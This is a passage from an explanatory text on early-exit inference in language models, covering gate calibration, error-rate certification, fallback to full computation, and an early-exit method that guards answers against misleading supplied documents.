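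*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that 50 labelled examples can restore most of a classifier's lost calibration, which is the match between its stated probabilities and how often it is right. Certifying a threshold is a different task. Even with no errors in 50 examples, an engineer couldn't rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, because a classifier with that error rate would still have a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of getting all 50 right. Ruling it out would take 59 examples without an error.

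*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee good exits. A gate that gives every token a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated if 70% are right, but its scores don't distinguish the tokens that need more layers from those that don't.

### Falling back to full computation

When calibration fails or an audit finds a problem, the simplest response is to run every layer. This gives up the savings but restores the full-compute model's behaviour for new requests. Many systems also fall back to the full model for individual tokens when confidence is low, which limits the speed-up. On a laptop, Kaplan's 7-billion-parameter model ran 1.12 times as fast when 26% of tokens exited early, and 1.35 times as fast when 60% did. The confidence check alone used 8.5% as much computation as the full network, and 38% as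 much in a model with half a billion parameters.

Falling back token by token doesn't help when the gate is confident and wrong, and it can't undo mistakes already in the text. On Kaplan's 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 sent more tokens through every layer but increased the number of correct arithmetic answers only from 10 to 11 out of 60.

The full-compute model can also be less reliable than an early exit. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) gave models misleading examples or documents along with a question. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell, because later layers relied more on the misleading material. When no layer is confident enough, their system ignores the supplied material and answers from the question alone.

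The method uses Learn then Test to limit how much worse the answers can be, on average, than answers given without the supplied material. The limit held across nine tasks, and the system ran more than 50% faster than with CALM's way of counting losses. But falling back to an answer without the material requires another run of the model and discards helpful documents as well as misleading ones. The guarantee is again an average, so it could fail if misleading documents became more common than in the calibration data.
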